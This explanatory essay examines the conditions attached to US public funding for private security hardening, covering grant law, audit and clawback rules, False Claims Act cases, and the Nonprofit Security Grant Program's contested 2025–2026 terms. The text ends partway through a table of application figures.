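# Conditions attached to public funding for private security hardening

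## What funding conditions are and when a firm accepts them

A funding condition is a duty or limit that a recipient accepts in return for public money. Governments attach conditions to many kinds of spending, including money for security hardening, which means physical, technical or organisational measures that make a site, network or company harder to attack or steal from. The money may buy gates and cameras for a place of worship, or help a telephone company replace equipment that the government considers a spying risk. The public has a reason to pay because a successful attack often hurts people well beyond the organisation attacked, and an organisation spending only its own money has little reason to consider those people's losses.

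Funders attach conditions to try to ensure that their money buys protection. But conditions burden the recipient, and a private organisation can usually turn the funding down. This problem now arises with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because proposals to help them with security include requirements for government access, incident reports and outside audits.

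### Grants, contracts and regulations

Under the U.S. Code (2021), a federal agency uses a grant when it mainly wants to transfer something of value to a recipient for a public purpose authorised by law and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect to be substantially involved, it uses a cooperative agreement. In research, substantial involvement usually means that a federal employee helps to guide the project or moves resources between its parts, according to OSTI's *Grants/Contracts Differences*, a comparison on a US Energy Department site. Ordinary oversight does not count. An agency uses a procurement contract to buy goods or services for the government's own direct use.

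A firm that wants to harden its own premises has more control under a grant than under a contract. According to OSTI, a grant recipient defines the scope of the work, owns the resulting intellectual property and may terminate at any time, while a contractor works to the government's description and has no right to terminate. Grants cannot cover classified work, so an agency that wanted a firm to build defences around classified threat information would presumably need a contract for that part.

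A funding condition binds only those who accept the money, whereas a regulation binds every organisation within its scope, whether or not it agrees or receives funding. The US Supreme Court has long compared federal spending laws to contracts, and it applied the comparison strictly in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026). A prisoner had sought damages from two state prison officials personally, under a law tied to federal prison funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026), the Court rejected the claim because the state had accepted the money and its terms, but the officials had not.

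The freedom to refuse funding is also a large part of a private recipient's legal protection. In a 2013 case about health grants, the U.S. Supreme Court said that "if a party objects to those limits, its recourse is to decline the funds". States can at least argue that an offer is so large that it amounts to compulsion. They won on that ground in 2012, after Congress made all their existing money for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, depend on accepting an expansion of it. Some lower courts doubt that private bodies can use this argument. When a group of care homes tried, a federal district court answered that they had made themselves dependent on federal money.

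Other limits do protect firms. A condition has to be clear before the recipient accepts it, and an agency can impose only what Congress has authorised. A condition must also relate to the purpose of the spending, but the Supreme Court has never struck one down for failing this test, according to the Congressional Research Service. So a funder has wide legal room to ask for things that have little to do with security.

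### Four kinds of condition

Some conditions determine who may apply. For example, a programme may accept applications only from nonprofit organisations. An organisation that already qualifies pays nothing extra to meet this condition.

Other conditions determine what the money can be spent on. In *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family-planning projects from offering abortion counselling or referrals. A clinic could still offer them outside the project if it kept that work physically and financially separate.

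Conditions on a recipient's conduct can apply beyond the funded project. Universities that receive federal funds must give military recruiters the same access to campus as other recruiters, whatever the funds pay for. The 2013 health-grant case set a limit on such conditions. The Court struck down Congress's requirement that organisations fighting HIV/AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, because it made them profess the government's view as their own, inside and outside the programme.

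Disclosure conditions require the recipient to give the funder information it might prefer to withhold. For example, a recipient of federal awards above $500,000 must promptly report credible evidence of crimes such as fraud or bribery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conditioning Federal Grant Awards* (2025).

Conduct and disclosure conditions are likely to be the most burdensome for a company with secrets to protect, because they can affect the whole firm, for example by opening its network diagrams to outsiders or limiting where it may do business. A rule against buying office furniture with a security grant requires little more than careful bookkeeping.

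A firm may not know all the terms when it signs. If an agency judges a recipient to be high-risk, it may add conditions for that recipient alone, such as more detailed financial reports, extra monitoring, or payment only after the recipient has spent its own money. The agency must first give its reasons and explain how the recipient can get the conditions lifted. Ordinary amendments to the agreement need both sides' consent.

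### How funders enforce conditions

The usual sanction concerns the money itself. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations), an agency facing a breach can start by imposing extra conditions. If it decides that these cannot cure the problem, it may:

- withhold payments until the recipient corrects the fault;
- disallow the cost of the activity in question, so that the grant no longer covers it;
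- suspend or terminate all or part of the award;
- refuse further money for the project, or start proceedings to suspend or debar the recipient, which can shut it out of other federal awards.

Withholding payment hurts a firm most in the middle of a project, when it has bills to pay, and termination can leave it with half a security system. Once the funder has paid in full, neither remedy has much force, so the funder needs a clawback, a right to recover money already paid. The CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidises domestic chip factories, attaches a clawback to its national-security terms. Debarment matters far more to a company with many federal contracts than to one with none.

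Penalties can be much larger than the original grant. The False Claims Act lets the government, or a whistleblower on its behalf, sue over false claims on public money. The civil penalty is $14,308 to $28,619 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015*, and the defendant also owes three times the government's damages. A court may reduce this to double damages in some circumstances, including when the defendant gives investigators everything it knows within 30 days. The Act also covers anyone who knowingly conceals or improperly avoids an obligation to pay the government, according to its text on govinfo, so a firm that hides money it owes under a clawback can incur a second, larger debt.

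A firm that certifies "we comply with the security plan" takes on a risk, and the size of that risk depends on how precisely anyone can tell whether the statement is true.

### The participation decision

An organisation's choice to take or decline the money, its participation decision, comes down to a comparison. Write V for the project's value to the firm, C for the firm's own share of the project's cost, and B for any non-cash benefit, such as government threat briefings. On the other side, K is the cost of compliance, R the expected repayment or penalty (the probability of a breach times what the firm would then owe), and L the value the firm puts on lost control or confidentiality. The firm accepts if:

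V − C + B > K + R + L

Suppose, using invented figures, that a component maker is considering a $10 million project to separate its design network from the internet and control access to its laboratories. The government offers $8 million, leaving the firm to pay $2 million. The firm values the better protection at $6 million, so it would not fund the whole project alone. It values the briefings at $0.5 million. Audits and record-keeping would cost it $1.2 million. It also sees a 5 percent chance of breaching the conditions and having to repay the full $8 million, an expected cost of $0.4 million.

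Suppose the funder now adds one condition, that government inspectors may copy the firm's technical documents. The firm fears leaks to competitors, so it doubles its estimate of L.

| Invented figures, $ million | Original terms | With the copying condition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Project's value to the firm (V) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Firm's own share of the cost (C) | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Non-cash benefit (B) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
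| **Net benefit** | **4.5** | **4.5** |
| Compliance cost (K) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Expected repayment (R) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lost control or confidentiality (L) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| **Cost of the conditions** | **3.1** | **4.6** |
| Surplus | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

The copying condition makes the firm refuse a grant it would otherwise accept. Doubling the paperwork would not, because with K at $2.4 million and the other original terms unchanged, the firm still comes out $0.2 million ahead. A harsher penalty alone would not either. If a breach meant paying $24 million, three times the grant, the expected cost would rise to $1.2 million and the surplus would fall to $0.6 million. But vague terms could make the firm refuse even with the ordinary $8 million clawback, if they led it to put its chance of a breach above 22.5 percent.

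The funder can also keep the condition and offer a larger grant. Another $200,000 would be enough for this firm to accept again, because the shortfall is small. However, the funder cannot observe L. It can check compliance costs against invoices, but only the firm knows how much it minds having an inspector in its laboratory, and it has an incentive to exaggerate while the terms are still being negotiated.

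The firm's calculation must also include the chance that the funder ends the award early. If a half-built system is worth nothing to the component maker, a termination risk of about 23 percent eliminates the original surplus, even with every other figure unchanged. In May 2026 the US Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, proposed changes to the Uniform Guidance, the general rules for managing federal grants. The changes would give agencies broader discretion to end awards and remove the agency-level appeal in such cases. *OMB Calls For More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards* (Mondaq, 2026), a legal analysis, predicts that the uncertainty will discourage investment in long-term projects. This is a lawyer's prediction, not a measurement, but the inequality implies the same effect. Congress has blocked the rule through 11 December 2026 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant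 Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026).

The inequality assumes that the firm would drop the project without the grant. If the firm would have gone ahead anyway, the grant saves it $8 million, and the test becomes whether $8 million plus the non-cash benefit exceeds the cost of the conditions. Such a firm will accept very demanding conditions. But the public then gets no extra walls or locks for its money, so any added security must come from the conditions themselves.

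### Strictness, take-up and selection

Strict terms may improve security more at each recipient but less overall, because fewer firms may accept them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder makes an offer to ten firms. Under light terms, nine accept and each gains one unit of security, for a total of nine. Under strict terms, four accept and each gains two units, for a total of eight. If a fifth firm accepted the strict terms, the total would be ten, more than under the light terms.

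If every grant costs the same, the strict programme produces eight units from four grants, while the light one produces nine units from nine. A funder who can afford only four grants should therefore prefer the strict terms. A funder with a larger budget might do better by offering both packages and paying more for the strict one. If the four willing firms took the strict terms and five others took the light ones, the total would be thirteen units. If the extra payment is too small, all nine will choose the light terms.

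The analysis so far has counted every firm equally, but in security the public usually has more at stake in some firms than in others, and the firms that accept may instead be the ones that need the money most. A firm that is short of cash and cannot borrow will accept conditions that a rich one refuses. A firm with unusually valuable secrets may have plenty of money and a very high L. The terms therefore affect which firms take part as well as how many, an effect called selection. Selection need not always work against the funder, because a firm with valuable secrets also has more to lose from theft and so may value the project more. Reasoning alone cannot settle which effect is stronger, and there is little hard evidence on who refuses. The main case where researchers measured it is the US bank rescue of 2008 and 2009.

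A single firm can determine whether light or strict terms do better. Suppose that a unit of security at one of the ten firms is worth ten times as much to the public as a unit at any other. If that firm would accept either package, the light terms yield 18 and the strict terms 26. If it would accept only the light terms, the totals are 18 and 8. If it would refuse both, they are 9 and 8. In that last case, a funder offering light terms could truthfully report that nine of the ten firms signed up, even though the firm that refused matters more to the public than the other nine combined.

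## Audit, record-keeping and repayment rules in US federal grants

US federal grants normally carry the same basic conditions on accounting, reporting, audit and repayment, whatever they pay for. These conditions are in the Uniform Guidance, which covers both a church buying cameras and a university buying microscopes. A programme's own statute takes precedence over the Guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Congress can therefore set stricter or looser terms for a particular kind of security spending.

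Suppose a nonprofit research institute wins a two-year, $1.5 million federal grant to put its laboratory computers on a separate network and control who enters the building. It spends $1.1 million in the first year and $400,000 in the second, and it has no other federal money.

### From award to closeout

The institute first needs internal controls, which are procedures to prevent money from being lost or misused, such as having one person approve an invoice and another pay it. Under eCFR's *§ 200.303 Internal controls*, it must also take "reasonable cybersecurity and other measures to safeguard information". That covers personal data and anything the agency designates, or the institute considers, sensitive, which could include the institute's unpublished designs. The cybersecurity wording took effect in October 2024, according to *Do Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Requirements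 Apply to Grants*, a guide by the consultancy Redstone GCI. OMB did not explain why it added the duty, according to *Uniform guidance and cybersecurity requirements* (2025) by the accounting firm Plante Moran. The rule does not define "reasonable", set a technical standard or require testing.

According to the eCFR, a cost must be necessary for the award, adequately documented, and no higher than a prudent person would pay in the circumstances. If a purchase also serves other work, the institute can charge the grant only for the project's share. For example, if a $60,000 firewall protects the project's laboratory and an equally large department outside the project, the institute can charge about $30,000. Some equipment purchases need the agency's prior written approval, and the institute can ask for approval of any other cost it is unsure about.

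The grant can also pay for some compliance work, which reduces K in the participation inequality. The institute can charge cybersecurity costs directly to the award if they relate directly to the award. For general overheads, a recipient without a negotiated rate can claim up to 15 percent of its modified total direct costs. This base excludes equipment and capital spending, which make up most of a typical hardening project. If only $200,000 of the institute's spending counts towards the base, it can claim at most $30,000 for all accounting, reporting and administration.

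During the project, the institute files financial and performance reports at least once a year and normally no more than once a quarter. Annual reports are due within 90 days and quarterly ones within 30. The performance report should compare results with the award's objectives and explain missed goals and cost overruns. If a supplier's failure threatens a milestone, the institute must tell the agency without waiting for the next report and set out a plan to fix the problem. The agency may also visit, in person or by video.

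The institute must keep its records for three years after it submits the final financial report, and longer if a lawsuit or audit is still open. For equipment records, the three years begin when the institute disposes of the equipment. If it disposes of the new door controllers after ten years, it must keep their purchase records for thirteen years in total.

The agency, inspectors general and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, may see any record pertinent to the award and interview staff about it. They keep this access for as long as the institute holds the records, even if that is longer than required. But agencies may not add other access requirements. The copying condition that made the hypothetical component maker refuse its grant would therefore probably need a basis in the programme's statute, at least for documents unconnected with the award.

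Giving documents to the agency can also expose a recipient's secrets. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal agencies' records, generally does not cover papers that stay with the recipient. Once the recipient gives the agency a network diagram, the Act generally applies to that copy, and the agency needs one of the Act's exemptions to keep it secret. A cautious recipient would therefore rather show an inspector the diagram on site than email it.

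When the grant period ends, the institute has 120 days to file its final reports and pay its remaining bills, and it must return any money it is not entitled to keep. The agency then closes the award, ideally within a year.

If the money had come through a state government, the institute would be a subrecipient, and the state would do most of the supervising. The state would have to assess the institute's risk of fraud and non-compliance, review its reports, and secure access to its records. The federal agency would have no direct legal relationship with the institute, but it would still monitor how well the state supervised it.

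### The single audit, and what companies face instead

eCFR's *§ 200.501 Audit requirements* requires an organisation that spends $1 million or more of federal money in its fiscal year to have an audit for that year. This is usually a single audit, in which an independent auditor examines the organisation's financial statements and tests whether it followed the rules of its main federal programmes. One audit serves all the federal agencies that fund the organisation. The threshold applies to total federal spending, so two grants of $600,000 spent in the same year would exceed it.

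Our institute needs an audit for its first year, when it spends $1.1 million. Because it has only one federal programme, it may be able to choose a narrower audit of that programme alone. It is exempt in its second year, but officials can still ask to see its records.

The audit rules exclude for-profit organisations, so they do not automatically apply to a company. If a company receives its money through another recipient, that recipient must decide how to check compliance and write the company's duties into the agreement. The recipient may audit the company before the award, monitor it during the work, or audit it afterwards. A company funded directly by an agency must check that agency's rules and the terms of its own award.

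The audit thresholds for companies are not always consistent. HHS OIG's *Commercial For Profit Organization Audits FAQs*, from the health department's inspector general, gives a threshold of $1 million, but guidance from NIH, the medical research agency within the same department, gives $750,000. A company spending $900,000 would need an audit under NIH's guidance but not under the inspector general's. The Energy Department has its own audit rule for companies, which also has a $750,000 threshold in FindLaw's copy. Under that rule, the auditor concentrates on the company's largest award or group of related awards.

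A company with a health department grant can choose between a financial audit of its awards and the kind of audit a nonprofit has. It must submit the results within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report or nine months after its fiscal year ends, whichever comes first. Companies also follow different cost rules, taken from federal procurement, according to Redstone GCI's *Are For-Profit Organizations with Grants or Subawards Required to Obtain a Single*. This may add little work for a firm that already sells to the government, since its accounts already follow those rules, but a firm that has never had a federal contract might need a new accounting system for one grant.

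### When a recipient breaks the terms

If the institute's auditor finds that $90,000 of cameras went to a staff car park outside the project, the agency may first impose special conditions, then withhold payments if those are not enough. It can also disallow the $90,000, which the institute must then refund with interest.

Termination does more damage. The institute can generally still charge the grant for costs it properly incurred before the termination date, but not for new ones. It could therefore recover the cost of cable already ordered but have no money to install it. If the agency terminates for a material failure to comply, it must also record this in SAM.gov, the government's database of organisations it funds and buys from. The entry stays there for five years, and other agencies must take it into account when considering the institute for larger awards. Debarment would rule the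 institute out altogether.

Beyond special conditions, the agency can use these remedies in any order or combination, but it must let the institute object and submit evidence.

After an award closes, the agency can still disallow costs because of a later audit, as long as it decides and notifies the institute before the record-retention period ends. Any payment above what the institute was entitled to becomes a debt to the government. This general power mainly covers money that a recipient misspent or never earned. If a burglar gets through a security door that the institute bought correctly, the burglary alone creates no debt. The CHIPS Act's clawbacks, by contrast, can reach properly spent money if the recipient later does something the Act forbids.

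### The 2025 order on grant oversight

An agency can already end a grant without accusing the recipient of anything. As of August 2026, eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination* allows termination under the award's terms if the award no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities". The law must authorise this, and the award must clearly set out the agency's termination rights.

President Trump sought a broader power in Executive Order 14332, issued in August 2025. The order told OMB to revise the grant rules so that discretionary grants permit "termination for convenience", according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). In procurement, this term means the government can end a contract simply because it no longer wants the work. OMB's proposed rule of May 2026 would let agencies end an award that "no longer advances agency priorities or the national interest", as the law firm Wiley reported in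 *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*. Recipients would probably struggle to predict when an agency might end their award on these grounds.

The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026), and opponents threatened to sue. OMB had aimed to put the new rules into effect on 1 October, but Congress froze them until 11 December. The freeze also covers any "substantially similar" rule, according to the text on govinfo. It is part of a temporary spending law that passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. Because that law also kept the government open, the votes are a poor measure of support for the freeze itself.

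OMB has continued to work on the revision. It consulted Native American tribes in November and promised to consider their comments before taking final action, according to Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026). At the start of December the old text was still in force and the freeze had about a week to run. The law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that OMB had asked for another temporary spending law, lasting until 31 March. Rosa DeLauro, the Democrat expected to lead the House spending committee, wants any final budget deal to block the rule, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

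The freeze covers only the government-wide rule. An agency can still try to write a broader ground for termination into its own awards, which led to a dispute over the Nonprofit Security Grant Program in 2026.

### How a false security certification becomes a fraud case

The False Claims Act becomes relevant when a recipient misstates its security while asking for federal money. Failing to secure a computer is not fraud. Suppose the institute has promised that every laboratory computer will require a second login step, such as a code from a phone. The Act would become relevant if the institute knew that 40 computers lacked this step but certified the work as complete and claimed its last $200,000.

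The government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, would have to show that the statement was false and that the institute knew this, deliberately ignored the truth, or was reckless about it. They would also have to show that the falsehood was material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. If the agency had known about the 40 computers and paid anyway, the institute would have a good defence.

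The government can try to settle materiality in advance by declaring that compliance with a condition is material to payment. According to National Law Review's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities*, a January 2025 executive order did this for grant certifications about discrimination. An agency could use similar wording for a cybersecurity certification, although a court could still look at how the agency acted in practice.

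In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle one such case. The company had reported a score of 104 for its security controls, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, and the company waited almost a year to correct the score it had reported.

In September 2025, Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles research contracts for the university, agreed to pay $875,000 to settle government allegations that a laboratory working for the military had not used antivirus software and that the university had reported a security score for a computing environment that did not exist. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team had brought the case. Insiders are well placed to spot a false certificate, and the False Claims Act gives those who bring such cases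 a share of what the government recovers.

Both cases arose from defence contracts. An earlier settlement was closer to grant funding because it involved federally funded rent assistance in New York. In 2024 the consultancy Guidehouse agreed to pay $7.6 million and its subcontractor Nan McKay $3.7 million over the programme's website. They had not completed a required security test before the site opened, and applicants' personal information was exposed within hours. The duty to test still came from the companies' contracts.

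I expect cybersecurity cases to remain harder to bring over ordinary grants than over defence contracts. Defence contracts can specify individual controls and a scoring method, so an investigator can compare the reported score with the real one. The Defense Department's certification scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, entered its contracts in November 2025, but it does not cover grants, according to Redstone GCI. A grant recipient usually promises only "reasonable" measures, and it is difficult to prove that the recipient lied about this unless it had no measures at all.

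### Do these duties improve security?

The general grant rules probably help ensure that security money is spent on security equipment. An institute that expects an audit is less likely to spend its camera budget on office furniture, and having to justify its prices makes it less likely to overpay a friend's company. But an institute can account for every dollar and still set up the equipment insecurely, for example by leaving the default password on new cameras.

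| Check | What it can establish about the money | What it can establish about protection |
|---|---|---|
| Financial report | Whether spending fits the award | Almost nothing |
| Single audit | Whether costs and procedures followed the rules | Sometimes, whether required controls exist |
| Site visit | Whether the equipment arrived | Whether it is installed and switched on |
| Performance report | Whether results justify the cost | Whatever security goal the agency chose to set |
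| Outside security test | Very little | Whether the defences stop the attacks tried |

The Uniform Guidance provides for the first four checks but does not require the last. An agency could partly make up for this through the performance report, because it is already supposed to give a clear standard for measuring results. For our institute, the goal might be that an outside tester, starting from the office network, fails to reach the laboratory computers. The institute could hire the tester itself and report the result without sending the agency details of its weaknesses.

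There is little evidence about the effect of these duties, and the best of it comes from contracts. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the contractors it examined did not consistently follow the specific security controls required of them. Some did not require strong passwords or a second login step. If firms neglected specific controls they had agreed to, a vaguer promise of reasonable cybersecurity seems unlikely to work better unless someone checks. The New York case suggests that checking can help, since Guidehouse and Nan McKay acknowledged that the missing test might have revealed the problem and prevented the exposure.

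The evidence on cost is somewhat better, though little of it concerns security. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of research institutions and federal agencies, researchers estimated that they spent about 44 percent of their federally funded research time on meeting requirements. That figure includes writing proposals, and the respondents had reason to overstate it. It still suggests that K can be large even when no single rule looks onerous.

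Testing security measures also costs money. When the Defense Department set up its certification scheme in 2024, it estimated that a small company would pay about $105,000 over three years for a mid-level outside assessment and the accompanying yearly statements. The estimate excluded the cost of installing the controls. That amount would be 7 percent of our institute's $1.5 million grant, but 70 percent of a $150,000 grant to a small charity.

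## The Nonprofit Security Grant Program and conditions unrelated to security

The Nonprofit Security Grant Program pays US charities, schools and places of worship to protect their buildings against terrorists and other violent extremists. It began in 2004 and grew after the 2018 shooting at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh, according to The Times of Israel's *Some US Jewish groups prefer risk of violence to security grants*. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it.

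In April 2025 DHS added terms about immigration, diversity programmes and boycotts of Israel to its grants. Some congregations then refused to apply, even though they wanted the cameras and reinforced doors.

### From application to award

The 2026 round offers $300 million, according to DHS's *Nonprofit Security Grant Program* (2026), the notice inviting applications. Half is for organisations in designated high-risk urban areas and half for those elsewhere. An organisation can ask for up to $200,000 per site and $600,000 per state, and it doesn't have to contribute its own money. In the 2025 round, most of the money went on cameras, reinforced doors and gates, entry controls, barriers and lighting. Organisations can also buy firewalls, guards and training, but DHS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Nonprofit Security Grant Program* (2025) ruled out facial recognition and licence-plate readers.

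A synagogue that wants $150,000 for doors and cameras can't apply to FEMA directly, because only state agencies can. It sends its state agency a project plan, a mission statement and an assessment of the building's weaknesses. The grant can't pay for the assessment. The synagogue must also supply short biographies and résumés, with the names and addresses of its leaders and board members.

The state scores and ranks the applications. FEMA then triples the scores of religious organisations, doubles those of secular schools and medical institutions, and adds 15 points for applicants that have never won a grant. DHS then checks the name and address of each likely recipient against US intelligence reporting and passes any concerns to FEMA. The Secretary of Homeland Security makes the final decision and may consider other factors.

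If the synagogue wins a grant, it becomes a subrecipient of the state. The state files financial reports every quarter and progress reports twice a year, so it needs regular figures from the synagogue. The synagogue may spend up to 5 percent of its grant, in this case $7,500, on administration.

Most of these conditions have an obvious security purpose. The assessment, for example, makes it harder to spend the grant on equipment the building doesn't need. But FEMA's performance targets mostly measure whether organisations fix the weaknesses they identified, and don't measure whether improvements such as new doors would stop an attacker.

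### Why paying first deters small organisations

The programme normally reimburses organisations after they have spent their own money. If our synagogue has $50,000 in the bank and needs $150,000 of equipment, it must find another $100,000 before it can pay its contractor. Borrowing that sum for six months at 9 percent would cost $4,500, which is modest compared with the price of the equipment. But a congregation that can't borrow may have to turn down a grant that would have covered the whole project.

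FEMA reviews every payment request before releasing money. It encourages recipients to answer its questions within three business days, and if their answers are inadequate, it may deny the request and make them start again. The synagogue also can't claim anything it buys before the award, so if it installs its doors while waiting for a decision, which took almost a year in the 2025 round, it has to pay for them itself.

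The organisations with the least cash are among those the programme is meant to help. In its 2026 notice, DHS wrote that nonprofits "tend to not have the resources, capital, or experience to secure facilities". It is unknown how many of them drop out because the programme pays by reimbursement. A bipartisan group of 36 House members raised the problem in August 2026, according to JNS's *Three dozen lawmakers tell Sec. Mullin that Nonprofit Security Grant Program rules*, but they argued about what "may deter" applicants, and JNS reported no count.

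### The April 2025 terms

The standard terms that DHS (2025) issued on 18 April generally applied to its new awards, and to subrecipients unless a term specified otherwise. One term, on immigration enforcement, required recipients to "honor requests for cooperation", such as joint operations, information sharing and short-term detention, and to "not leak or otherwise publicize the existence of an immigration enforcement operation". Recipients had to certify under penalty of perjury that they would comply, and require their subrecipients to do the same.

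DHS evidently wrote many of these conditions for police forces and jails, since synagogues don't hold detainees. But some could still affect a synagogue, which has information about its members and might want to warn them about a raid.

A second term required recipients to certify three things about their wider activities:

- They would not run programmes that "advance or promote DEI, DEIA, or discriminatory equity ideology" in ways that break federal anti-discrimination law. DEI means diversity, equity and inclusion, and the extra A stands for accessibility.
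- They would not engage in a "discriminatory prohibited boycott", which the terms defined as refusing to do business with Israeli companies or with companies operating in Israel.
- They would not run "any program that benefits illegal immigrants or incentivizes illegal immigration".

The first promise covers only programmes that break existing law, although a recipient may not know which programmes the administration considers unlawful. The third promise has no such limit, so a church food bank that never asks about immigration status could break it without breaking any other law.

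If the Secretary found a violation of any of these promises, DHS could suspend or end the award, and "all amounts received" would become a debt to the government. Unlike the general grant rules, this clause could require a church that had correctly spent $200,000 on gates to repay all of it because the Secretary found a violation at its food bank.

### What officials said about the terms

In June 2025, government lawyers told a court that the immigration conditions would not apply to the nonprofit programme, and a late-July notice seemed to confirm this, as The Times of Israel reported. But DHS's notice of 13 August warned that an immigration condition "may be material" to the award. It added, "No final agency decision has been made as of the date of this publication."

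The August warning threatened remedies if a state, territory or local government failed to comply, but did not mention nonprofits. A synagogue could still lose its funding through no fault of its own, because a state whose award ends must also end its subawards.

Amy Spitalnick, head of the Jewish Council for Public Affairs, said she had been told that the August wording was a mistake. This did little to reassure others. On 25 August the Mitten Synod, a regional Lutheran body, told its congregations that grant recipients had to certify that they would cooperate with immigration agents (Mitten Synod, 2025).

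In November DHS told Spitalnick's organisation that the immigration-cooperation term did not apply, according to The Forward's *Jewish leaders escalate concerns about unclear political conditions on federal security grants*. DHS did not correct the notice. A government FAQ advised recipients to consult a lawyer about whether a grant could bring restrictions that conflicted with their religious beliefs. Consulting one adds to the cost of compliance before an organisation has bought any security equipment.

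The standard terms that DHS (2026) issued in April 2026 left the immigration-cooperation term to be decided programme by programme. They kept the certifications about diversity programmes and illegal immigrants but dropped the one about boycotts. The 2026 notice then settled most of the question for nonprofits:

| Term | 2025 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with immigration enforcement | Undecided in the August notice; DHS later said it did not apply | Does not apply |
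| No programme that benefits illegal immigrants | In the standard terms, with no exemption in the August notice | Does not apply |
| No unlawful diversity programme | Applies | Applies, except where courts have blocked it |
| No prohibited boycott | In the April 2025 terms | Absent from the revised certification |
| FEMA may end an award that no longer advances the national interest | Absent from the August notice | Applies to discretionary awards |

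The 2026 notice removed both immigration promises, so the 36 House members' complaint that the 2025 compliance requirements had remained was too broad. But anyone asking for payment must still state whether a subrecipient's work or mission "involves supporting aliens", even if FEMA's money doesn't pay for that work, and whether the subrecipient has any diversity practices. The notice doesn't make clear what FEMA will do with the answers, so a congregation that helps refugees could reasonably worry that a truthful answer would delay its payment.

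### Ending an award in the national interest

The 2026 notice lets FEMA end an award "for convenience, including if the award no longer advances the national interest". This clause applies only to discretionary awards, not to grants that the law entitles a recipient to receive. DHS describes the nonprofit programme as competitive, so its awards probably count as discretionary. The clause's wording resembles that of the government-wide rule that Congress has frozen.

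FEMA's August 2025 notice already let it end an award if it changed the programme's goals and decided that the award would not serve the new ones. The new ground also lets it end an award without reference to the programme's goals. Our synagogue could install every door on time and still lose its grant for reasons unrelated to security, its own conduct or the programme.

If an award ends midway, the organisation can generally still charge costs it properly incurred before the termination, so the House members' fear that it would get no reimbursement is probably overstated. But if the synagogue has signed a $150,000 contract and $60,000 of the work is done, it may have to pay for the rest itself or pay to get out of the contract, and a small congregation has few ways to insure against that.

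### Who refused and who applied first

In August 2025 dozens of mostly progressive Jewish groups signed an open letter rejecting the terms. They included advocacy organisations such as Bend the Arc and Jewish Voice for Peace, and several congregations, including Kolot Chayeinu in Brooklyn and Temple Beth El in Stamford, Connecticut. Some of the advocacy groups may never have planned to apply, so not every signature necessarily represents a lost application.

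Other synagogues decided on their own. Jill Maderer, the senior rabbi at Rodeph Shalom in Philadelphia, wrote, "We do not comply so we will not apply." Another rabbi told The Times of Israel that the terms required his congregation to break the commandment to welcome strangers. He would speak only anonymously because he feared a public protest could endanger two refugees in his community.

A larger grant would be unlikely to change that rabbi's mind. If the term for lost control in the participation inequality rises by a finite amount, the funder can offset it with more money. But no amount would make the deal acceptable to someone who believes that taking the money is forbidden. The funder has to change the condition or do without that recipient.

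When Congress was considering the Nonprofit Security Grant Program in 2004, some large Jewish organisations opposed it because they thought government money for houses of worship threatened the separation of church and state. They included the American Jewish Committee, the Anti-Defamation League and the Union for Reform Judaism. That opposition largely faded as attacks on Jewish institutions increased, according to The Forward.

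Spitalnick shared many of the refusers' concerns but urged congregations to apply. She argued that the terms would bind them only if they accepted the money, and that the administration might drop the terms before then. The Jewish Federations of North America also encouraged organisations to apply while it lobbied for changes.

This was good advice for an organisation that had the staff time to apply. It could still refuse an award after applying, whereas missing the deadline meant waiting for the next round. By the time FEMA announced the 2025 awards in July 2026, DHS had disclaimed the immigration-cooperation term, but the diversity certification remained. An organisation that expected to refuse the award might hesitate to spend scarce staff time on an application.

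### The case for the terms

DHS defended the terms by saying that it would "no longer fund grant projects that don't align with President Trump's priorities" and that grants would not support diversity agendas or illegal immigrants. DHS also claimed in its April 2026 terms that all its grant programmes are connected to immigration, law enforcement or national security.

A better argument than either of these is that money is interchangeable. A $150,000 security grant can free $150,000 of an organisation's own budget for other work, so a government that opposes that work has some reason to care about more than how the grant itself is spent. It can also argue that a promise to obey anti-discrimination law adds no burden for an honest recipient, because the law already applies.

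The first argument is weak for a congregation that would not have bought the cameras without the grant, because the grant frees up none of its money. The second omits the penalty, since a recipient that sincerely believes its programme for Jews of colour is lawful may still lose the whole grant if the Secretary disagrees. Jewish Members of Congress (2026) wrote in January that the terms would "divert limited funds and restrict the religious conscience" of Jewish institutions. They asked DHS to waive every term that did not directly concern security.

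Even if the government's arguments succeed, they justify the terms as immigration or civil-rights policy. They are not evidence that a synagogue becomes harder to attack when it promises to avoid certain diversity programmes. The grant makes the site safer by funding doors and cameras, and a congregation that refuses the promise doesn't get that funding.

### Did the terms reduce applications?

Eric Fingerhut, who heads the Jewish Federations, said in early 2026 that the terms had deterred some organisations from applying. He had no estimate of how many, and the application totals don't show this either.

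| Round | Applications | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 3,470 | 1,821 | 52% |
| 2023 | 5,257 | 2,201 | 42% |
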